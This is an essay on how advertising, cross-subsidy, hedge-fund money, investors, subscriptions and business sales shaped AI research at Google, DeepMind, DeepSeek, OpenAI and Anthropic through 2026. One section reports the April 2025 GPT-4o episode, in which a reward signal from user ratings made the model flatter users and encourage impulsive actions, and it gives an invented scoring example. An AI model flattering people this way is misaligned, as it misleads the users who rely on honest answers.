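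By late 2026 the position had reversed. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. AI companies no longer depend on what game players want, but their own past choices may restrict them. Hooker points out that a new chip is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years, so designers build chips for calculations that customers already need. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Chips that favour the Transformer could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model roughly drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

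### What an advertising company needs

In 2017 advertising supplied about $95 billion of the $111 billion in revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. At Facebook, now called Meta, it supplied 98 percent. Both companies had to decide which advertisement to show each person, and in a simplified form the calculation is

expected income = price per click × probability of a click

If an advertiser offers $2 per click and its ad has a 1 percent chance of being clicked, showing the ad earns an average of 2 cents. An ad with a $1 offer and a 3 percent chance earns 3 cents, so the company selling the space should show that one instead. Better predictions of who will click therefore bring in money at once. An improvement that raised Google's advertising revenue by 1 percent in 2017 would have added about $950 million that year.

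Other AI abilities helped advertising companies less directly. Speech recognition served people who wanted to speak their searches into their phones, and translation let people read more of the web. Google and Facebook stored billions of photographs without useful descriptions, and image recognition could make them searchable by identifying what they showed.

Google set up Google Brain in 2011, and its neural networks were soon recognising speech on Android phones. In 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres, so it designed its own chip for neural networks. Facebook opened a research laboratory under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image recognition, in December 2013. The next year, its researchers described a program that could judge whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 percent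 accuracy, compared with about 97.5 percent for people. Facebook later used image recognition to describe photographs to blind users.

These abilities fit what the two companies needed, but they were also the ones at which neural networks were improving fastest. In robotics, by comparison, Google bought several companies in 2013, then sold the best known, Boston Dynamics, in 2017 without having produced a home robot. Google had plenty of money and some interest, so the difficulty of the problem explains the delay better than a lack of sponsors does.

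### The Transformer

Google's most influential AI research began as work on translation. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, updating a summary after each word. Each update depended on the previous one, so on a chip with hundreds of processors, many were idle.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed the Transformer, which can process all the words of a training sentence at once. It gives each word three lists of numbers. The query represents what information would help to interpret the word, the key is what other words' queries are compared with, and the value is the information the word can pass on. The model combines them like this:

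Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of words. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

In the sentence "the ship missed the port because it was late", the query for "it" might score 16 with the key for "ship" and 8 with the key for "port". Vaswani and colleagues used queries of 64 numbers, so the model divides both scores by 8, the square root of 64, leaving 2 and 1. If we ignore the other words, softmax gives "ship" a share of 73 percent and "port" 27 percent. The model's new description of "it" therefore comes mostly from "ship". Nobody has to write a rule about pronouns, because training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys.

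The researchers tested the Transformer on data from an annual translation contest. The usual measure, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words the machine's version shares with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The earlier systems in this table combined several models, while the Transformer was a single one:

| System | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier system | 26.30 | 41.16 |
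| Facebook's system | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 |

"Attention Is All You Need" gives the Transformer's English-to-French translation score as 41.0 in one passage, which would put it slightly behind the combined systems. The saving in computation was clearer, since the researchers trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, using about a fiftieth of the calculations that Facebook's combined system had needed for French.

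Google needed translation, and the task came with millions of example sentences and an agreed score. But Vaswani and colleagues mainly wanted to fit the method to the chips by removing the wait between one word and the next. Facebook's system had also replaced word-by-word reading, using a different technique. Two advertising companies with similar chips and the same application were therefore working on the same problem within months of each other. If Google had given up on translation in 2016, somebody would probably have found a design almost as good before long.

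The Transformer proved useful for far more than translation. The paper included a test on analysing English grammar, and other researchers soon used the design for general language models. Work on an application did advance general AI here, but Google, which paid for it, wasn't the only company to benefit. Google published the method, competitors built on it, and by 2023 all eight of the paper's authors had left the company.

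### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to pursue general AI, is a better test of how much an advertising company directs the research it pays for. Its balance sheet showed about £13.7 million in cash at the end of 2012. Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes, but Google later made agreements with the Pentagon.

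British companies have to file accounts, so DeepMind's finances are unusually easy to follow. These figures, in millions of pounds, come from its filings, including DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, and from press reports on them:

| Year | Sales to other Alphabet companies | Administrative expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
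| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019 and covered much of it by borrowing from its owner. It owed £1.04 billion by the end of 2018, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported. The borrowing in effect became a gift in 2019, when an Irish company in the Google group waived loans and interest worth £1.1 billion, according to DeepMind.

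The profits that followed depended on an agreement to provide research to another company in the Alphabet group. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) points out that DeepMind sold nothing directly to consumers or outside companies. Between 2019 and 2020, its sales within the group rose by about £560 million, while expenses rose by £63 million. Alphabet controlled both the buyer and the seller, so it could decide whether DeepMind made a profit. For 2023, DeepMind recorded a £175 million dividend, which returned some of the money to the group.

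Some of the research was useful to Google. DeepMind developed a more natural computer voice for Google's assistant, and software that it said cut the energy used to cool data centres by up to 40 percent. These results may have justified part of the internal sales, but the accounts don't give a price for any project.

### Games first, then proteins

DeepMind became famous for work that no customer had ordered. In December 2013, shortly before Google bought the company, its researchers described a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one.

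Games suited research on learning by trial and error because a program could play millions of them without breaking anything, and the score gave it a reward that could be checked automatically. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had also designed video games. DeepMind chose games before Google bought it, so advertising money can't explain that choice, though it can help to explain the scale of DeepMind's later work. One version of AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics chips and more than 1,200 ordinary processors.

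Predicting how proteins fold had a clearer practical use. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and knowing the shape can help scientists design drugs. Finding it in a laboratory could take months or years. Since 1994, biologists had run a contest in which teams predicted shapes that the organisers knew but hadn't published. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold program reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

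Drug companies would have paid for DeepMind's protein predictions, but DeepMind gave them away for more than 200 million proteins. Alphabet set up a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021, after DeepMind's main success with proteins. Three people familiar with the effort told Reuters that Hassabis had made a Nobel Prize a business objective, according to The Indian Express, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper won one. A drug company might have funded the protein work too, but it would have had little reason to start with Atari games. The available evidence therefore suggests that DeepMind chose problems more because they interested its leaders and had a clear score than because a buyer wanted the results.

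DeepMind's choices also affected people it didn't pay, so a rich laboratory can evidently set the test for a field without giving grants. Sam Work interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in 2016. One, an academic, had seen reviewers reject papers for lacking experiments on Atari games. Interviewees also thought that ignoring whatever was fashionable could damage a career.

### A hedge fund's side project

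High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, uses AI to predict share prices. Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 for an AI side project. He kept buying them even though the fund was apologising to its investors for losing money at around the same time, as TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025) recounts.

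High-Flyer acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, according to Wikipedia's *Liang Wenfeng*. The restrictions came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and investors rushed to fund similar models. A Chinese start-up that waited for those investors could legally buy only weaker chips. High-Flyer paid for its chips with trading profits, and having that money before the restrictions may have been more valuable than having a larger sum a year later.

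In May 2023 Liang announced that High-Flyer would pursue general AI, and launched DeepSeek. He was wary of venture capitalists because they wanted quick revenue. Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025) reports that he owned 84 percent of DeepSeek, and that people tied to High-Flyer held the rest. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, tried to invest, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*.

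DeepSeek's first release, in November 2023, was a model for writing code. It released a general language model later that month and one for mathematics early in 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had trained an experimental version by rewarding results that could be checked, such as code that passed tests. During training, that version's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

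DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund, but it began with programming and mathematics rather than finance. Laboratories with paying customers were doing the same, which is some evidence that those abilities came early because software can check the answers. However, DeepSeek's researchers read the same papers as everyone else and could see what had worked for OpenAI, which weakens this evidence.

Freedom from investors had more effect on how DeepSeek distributed its models. The company let anyone download them, charged low prices and put little effort into a consumer product until 2025. It was still short of chips, however. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that export restrictions were. The company responded with designs that save computation by using only a small part of the model for each word. The American restrictions probably influenced its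 methods more than High-Flyer did.

### How free was the money?

Cross-subsidy can resemble the open-ended funding that ARPA gave its favoured laboratories in the 1960s, because in both cases a wealthy funder chose a few people and let them decide what to work on. One of Work's interviewees felt less pressure over the direction of research in a company than at a university, where every project needed publications and a new grant application. Cross-subsidy also gave researchers an alternative to defence money, which several of them disliked taking.

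Researchers' freedom varied even within a single company. Advertising paid for both Google's translation researchers, who had a product to improve, and DeepMind's Go researchers, who did not. That freedom also depended on decisions the researchers couldn't influence. One person whom Work interviewed had lost a job when a company closed a protected group of machine learning "superstars". Another left because the company had turned to outside clients and wanted quicker results. A government can also change what it funds, but American researchers in the 1960s could apply to several agencies.

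Alphabet could be patient partly because DeepMind's expenses were small, at less than 0.6 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2019. Even a complete failure would hardly have affected Alphabet's profits. Google also had little reason to rush out a chatbot, which might have given wrong answers under its name and reduced clicks on advertisements.

ChatGPT changed that calculation by threatening the search business that paid for the research. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made the new unit responsible for its competing models. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, gives the company's mission as to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The filing for 2024 says the company specialises in developing AI systems and that its mission is to "build AI responsibly". The directors wrote that the merger had no impact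 on the company's operations, but they were describing a legal entity whose staff worked for other parts of Alphabet.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day. A Reuters source expected his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to make Google's Gemini models more product-oriented, and managers in the cloud business welcomed the change. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that nobody had forced Hassabis out and that he preferred science to running a technology business. Google's models were then about six months behind the best at coding. AI had also become too expensive for Google to treat as a side project, since spending on equipment had made the company's free cash flow negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. Meta moved in a similar direction in 2025, when it cut jobs at its research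 laboratory, hired a separate group to build more powerful models, and lost LeCun.

DeepSeek stayed independent for longer, but its costs were rising too. High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6 percent on average in 2025 and may have earned more than $700 million in fees, according to FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025*. Those fees would far exceed the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model, but that $5.6 million excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

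In June 2026 DeepSeek accepted outside money for the first time, in a round of about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied roughly $3 billion of it. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the other investors, except for a state-backed fund, received no votes and can't sell for five years. Liang had told them that he would put general AI ahead of short-term profit. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that some investors have nevertheless pressed the company to charge for more of its products. DeepSeek is also enlarging the teams that build AI agents for complex work. Liang doesn't have to obey his investors, but if DeepSeek needs billions more for computers, it may still have to develop what customers will buy.

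## OpenAI's changing sources of money, 2015–2026

Like DeepMind and DeepSeek, OpenAI set out to build general AI, but it didn't have profits from a search engine or a hedge fund to support it. Since 2015 it has drawn on donations, investment, licence fees, subscriptions and advertising, roughly in that order, and it added most of these because the earlier sources didn't bring in enough money. Its stated aim hardly changed, which makes it easier to see whether a new source of money changed the research.

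### Donations, games and a robot hand

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with $1 billion in commitments from donors. OpenAI said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, together about 14 percent of the announced $1 billion.

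Musk suspended his quarterly donations to OpenAI in 2017, during an argument over who would control it. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it sought, according to The Verge's report on Altman's later court testimony.

The best record of the early research is a set of emails that OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued it. OpenAI chose which ones to release, but the founders wrote them before they knew how the work would turn out. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director and one of AlexNet's creators, reported on a program that played the video game Dota 2 and on a robot hand learning to handle objects. He saw self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, as a key path to general AI, because the opponent improves as fast as the player does. Donors had no use for a program that played Dota, but their funding was open-ended.

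A month later Sutskever predicted that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing unproven theorem, consistently win programming contests and hold convincing conversations. Convincing chatbots came first, about two years late, and in 2026 robotics was still the furthest from his prediction. The forecast records what a leading researcher expected before investors or customers had any say.

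OpenAI also learned from the Dota work that it needed far more computing power, and this need changed its funding. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. AI Business (2019) reports that cloud computing cost OpenAI $7.9 million in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the new chips would have taken more than half of a year's budget.

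### Investors before customers

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed billions of dollars, that its day-to-day work was "not changing" and that it would concentrate on new technology instead of commercial products.

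When an interviewer asked Altman at a public event that spring how OpenAI would make money, he replied, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue," according to the journalist Brian Merchant. The company had told investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, points out that some of the money might return to Microsoft, because OpenAI would buy computing from its cloud business. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology OpenAI developed that fell short of general AI. OpenAI planned to license some of its technology rather than build a product of its own, which it said "would mean changing our focus". Donations soon became a negligible source of money,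 and in 2024 the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's work on language began to succeed while donors were still paying for it, so Microsoft's later investment doesn't explain the turn from games to language. In 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". In June 2018 OpenAI used Google's Transformer in the first GPT, a language model that it trained on a large collection of books. That December Altman wrote to Musk that language was progressing fast and that he hoped for "a good dialogue bot" within a year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it created the new company.

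Investment had more effect on the size of the models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, while GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on chips that Microsoft supplied, had 175 billion. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million. OpenAI spent $51 million as a nonprofit in 2018, so it could have paid for one such run, though probably not for the failed experiments before it. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, by Altman's account, and donors had never given OpenAI that much in a year. Without investors, OpenAI might have built something like GPT-3 a little later, but it would have struggled to build GPT-4.

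### Why the robotics team closed

OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019. It had learned in simulation, from the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, but it solved the hardest scrambles only a fifth of the time. A year later OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research, and the decision became public in July 2021.

Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led OpenAI's robotics team, said that the company made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics didn't have enough. Text was already plentiful on the web, but a physical robot has to collect data one attempt at a time, and its parts wear out. The company also said that training models on human feedback had proved a faster way to advance its work on learning by trial and error.

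A shortage of money can't have been the main reason OpenAI stopped its robotics work, because it was much richer in 2020 than when it bought the robot hand. But Zaremba also said that a robotics company would have continued, and OpenAI had nearly become part of one. Early in 2018 Musk proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but OpenAI's staff didn't want to work there. Tesla needed self-driving cars and later started building humanoid robots, so it would have had good reasons to keep the team and give it the chips that instead went to language models. The robots might still not have worked much sooner, given how little Google got from the robot companies it bought. OpenAI began recruiting for robotics again around 2024.

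### GPT-3 for hire

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers use GPT-3 over the internet. A developer's program sent text to the model and received a continuation, and OpenAI charged by the length of the text. OpenAI left developers to find applications. Altman later said that the company had taken four and a half years to launch a product and had built the technology "without any idea of who our customers were going to be" (Fortune, 2023). By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and Microsoft had acquired an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

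The most important application began when researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write very simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. They trained a new version, Codex, on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. On a test of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, while Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt. In June 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant built on Codex that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. A year later GitHub began charging $10 a month for it.

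OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, owned GitHub and so already had millions of programmers as customers. That probably made programming an early priority. But a general model showed the first signs of programming ability before anyone had ordered a programming assistant, and software could check the answers automatically. A laboratory with a different investor would have noticed this too, though it might have taken a year or two longer to turn it into a product.

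Licensing paid for only a small part of the research. OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million in 2022 and lost about $540 million. The developers' prompts may have been worth more to OpenAI than their fees. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers to prompts, many of them submitted to GPT-3 by customers, and used the results to train a model to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

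### Subscriptions

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, and a million people signed up within days. In January 2023 Microsoft made a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion, on top of the $3 billion it had put in since 2019, according to Fortune (2023). ChatGPT's popularity doesn't fully explain that investment, because the companies were already negotiating in October, before the release. OpenAI didn't start selling ChatGPT subscriptions, at $20 a month, until February 2023, so subscribers didn't pay for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished in August 2022.

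Subscriptions soon became the main source of revenue, although most users never bought one. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Is Already Stalling Out on New Subscribers* reports that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were paying in October 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the number of paying customers a year later at about 100 million, or 8.5 percent of roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of those customers paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $24 billion a year. The true figure is uncertain because many pay less for the Go plan and some pay $200 a month.

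These customers seem to have had little influence on which abilities OpenAI worked on hardest. The company's researchers found in 2025 that only about 4 percent of consumers' messages to ChatGPT concerned programming. Most people wanted practical advice, information or help with writing. Yet from 2024 OpenAI put much effort into reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1, training them by trial and error, partly on mathematics and programming. This work was closer to what Sutskever had wanted in 2017 than to what the average subscriber asked for.

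### When users' ratings became a reward

Consumers directly affected how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI improves a trained model by having it write answers, scoring them with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer.

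An invented example shows how such a signal can change the result. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can respond with honest criticism or praise. The main signal gives the criticism 0.8 and the praise 0.5, while the signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70 percent of the weight, criticism scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. If the two signals have equal weight, praise scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes the model more flattering even though nobody at the company wanted that.

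Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company thought that the new signal from the thumbs-up button, together with several other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the button may be only part of the cause.

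Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery, planned a trial stage for volunteers and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

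The episode shows that consumers' ratings are a flawed guide to research, because people can rate a bad answer highly. It isn't evidence that consumers led to any capability being developed sooner, since it concerns the model's manner.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the ads appear on the free version and the Go plan, and that OpenAI says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

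Companies usually describe a new business like this by its run-rate (or annualised) revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The figures below come from The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The shares are approximate, and the first uses February's total.

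| Date in 2026 | Advertising run rate | OpenAI's total run rate | Advertising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $0.1 billion | $25 billion | 0.4% |
| End of August | $1 billion | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
| 30 November | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |

The last row exaggerates the growth. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* explains that Friar, the finance chief, calculated the figure from a single day, the online sales event Cyber Monday. She said she didn't want to oversell it. The figure amounts to about $8.2 million for that day, and 4 percent is probably a better estimate of advertising's normal share.

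Advertising has had less than a year to affect research, and there is no sign yet that it has changed which abilities OpenAI develops. Advertising may matter more if it grows as planned. In April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

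### The end of the side quests

The clearest change in OpenAI's priorities came in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told staff to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The company then closed Sora, a video-generation app launched only the previous September, and dropped plans for video in ChatGPT. It also stopped handling purchases inside ChatGPT after six months. A device that OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive won't ship before February 2027, but hardware is often late, and the delay may be unrelated to the new priorities.

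Sora had competed with other research for chips. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, that its daily users had fallen from a peak of a million to less than half that, and that OpenAI moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products. The Daily Upside cites a much higher estimate of $15 million a day for the cost of running the app. Either way, OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers who paid more.

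OpenAI merged ChatGPT, its browser and its coding tool, Codex, into one desktop app. It also worked harder on agents, which Business Today (2026) describes as the ability businesses were most willing to pay for. In October it released a cheaper model for high-volume office work such as processing invoices.

Consumers still supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time of these cuts, and businesses 40 percent, so video might have survived if the largest existing group of customers had decided the matter. OpenAI was responding to where it expected growth, and to Anthropic, whose coding tools were winning business customers. It also wanted to impress investors before selling shares to the public. Sora had other problems too, including complaints about fake videos of celebrities and the risk of copyright claims. Even so, the cuts are better evidence that money changed OpenAI's order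 of work than anything from 2019, because the company moved computing power from one ability to another for openly commercial reasons. Friar said in December, however, that OpenAI was still investing in models that handle images as well as text.

### Revenue and the investors

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 percent more than in the second, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Customers therefore covered 48 percent of its spending of about $20.9 billion, which leaves out whatever the adjustment excludes. In the second quarter, they covered 40 percent, with revenue of $6.7 billion and a loss of $10.1 billion.

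These percentages overstate how much of the research customers paid for. A large part of OpenAI's spending goes on answering users' questions, including those of more than a billion people who pay nothing. If serving everyone cost $10 billion in the third quarter, no revenue would have been left for research. If it cost $5 billion, about $5 billion would have been left for research, salaries and everything else. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would settle this.

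Investors' money is much easier to see. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 it secured a funding round of $120 billion, about nine times as much. It ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which must have come from investors, because the company had spent more than it earned. (A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million made little difference at this scale.)

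Until at least 2025, chat revenue helped OpenAI more by attracting investors than by paying for research. Investors have sometimes funded AI labs without such revenue. Microsoft put in its first $1 billion when OpenAI had no plan for making money, and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, raised about $3 billion without a product. But nobody has raised $120 billion that way, and OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users and fast-growing sales made it plausible that a much larger investment would pay off.

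OpenAI depended heavily on revenue growth, which stalled in late 2026. Its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Sales had jumped after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, but GPT-6.2 was less well received. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) argues that the AI industry's financing depends more on how fast its revenue grows than on how large it is. OpenAI had also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, 15 times its run-rate revenue.

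OpenAI reduced its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. The $10 billion reduction was as much as all its customers had paid in the third quarter. Investors had become more cautious about AI companies that autumn, so it is hard to say how much of their reaction was due to OpenAI's own sales.

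## Anthropic and the sale of programming, 2021–2026

OpenAI dropped its side projects in March 2026 to try to catch up with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Dario Amodei, who had led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. It is now a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Daily Sabah attributes its rise to an early focus on training its Claude models to write code, which steadily attracted businesses. In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies, which built Claude into their products.

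### What customers paid

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million. The later figures below come from Daily Sabah and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The last column divides revenue by the sum of revenue and operating loss, which is roughly the company's operating costs.

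| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

OpenAI's customers covered about 48 percent of its spending in the same third quarter, although OpenAI adjusts its loss, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, while it was in dispute with the Pentagon. Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss when the shares rose in value.

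According to The Indian Express, computing was Anthropic's largest expense in the first half of 2026, at $8.95 billion, or 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier. That includes the chips used to answer customers' requests and to train new models.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was usually far above the revenue it had recorded. The run rate was $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July. It reached $9 billion by the end of the year and $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Recorded revenue for 2025 was only about half the year-end run rate, because sales had been much lower for most of the year. The two measures agree better over short periods. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion annualized, which is close to the May run rate. Kahawatungu's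 *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that the October prospectus left the latest run rate blank.

Early in 2026, Epoch AI compared how fast Anthropic and OpenAI had grown since each passed a run rate of $1 billion. Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, so Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year if both trends continued. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI by then, since OpenAI reached $40 billion only at the end of August. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, less than the 78 percent a quarter needed to grow tenfold a year. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is less than fivefold a year.

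The slowdown has at least two possible explanations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent is nearly saturated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a run of unpopular Anthropic models and a strong model from OpenAI, and expects sales to recover. One quarter's results aren't enough to decide between them.

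### How much of it was programming

Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how much of this money came from programming, because the figures published from the prospectus divide revenue by how customers pay. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that in 2025 about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions. A customer who pays by use could be writing software or summarising contracts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company named several uses, including coding, research and analysis.

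What people do with Claude is better documented. In 2025 coding made up about 44 percent of the traffic from other companies' software and 36 percent of use on Claude's own website, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Anthropic has also found that about half of agents' tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file or look something up) concerned software. These figures measure activity, so programming's share of revenue could be higher if coding requests are longer than average, or lower if large software companies get discounts.

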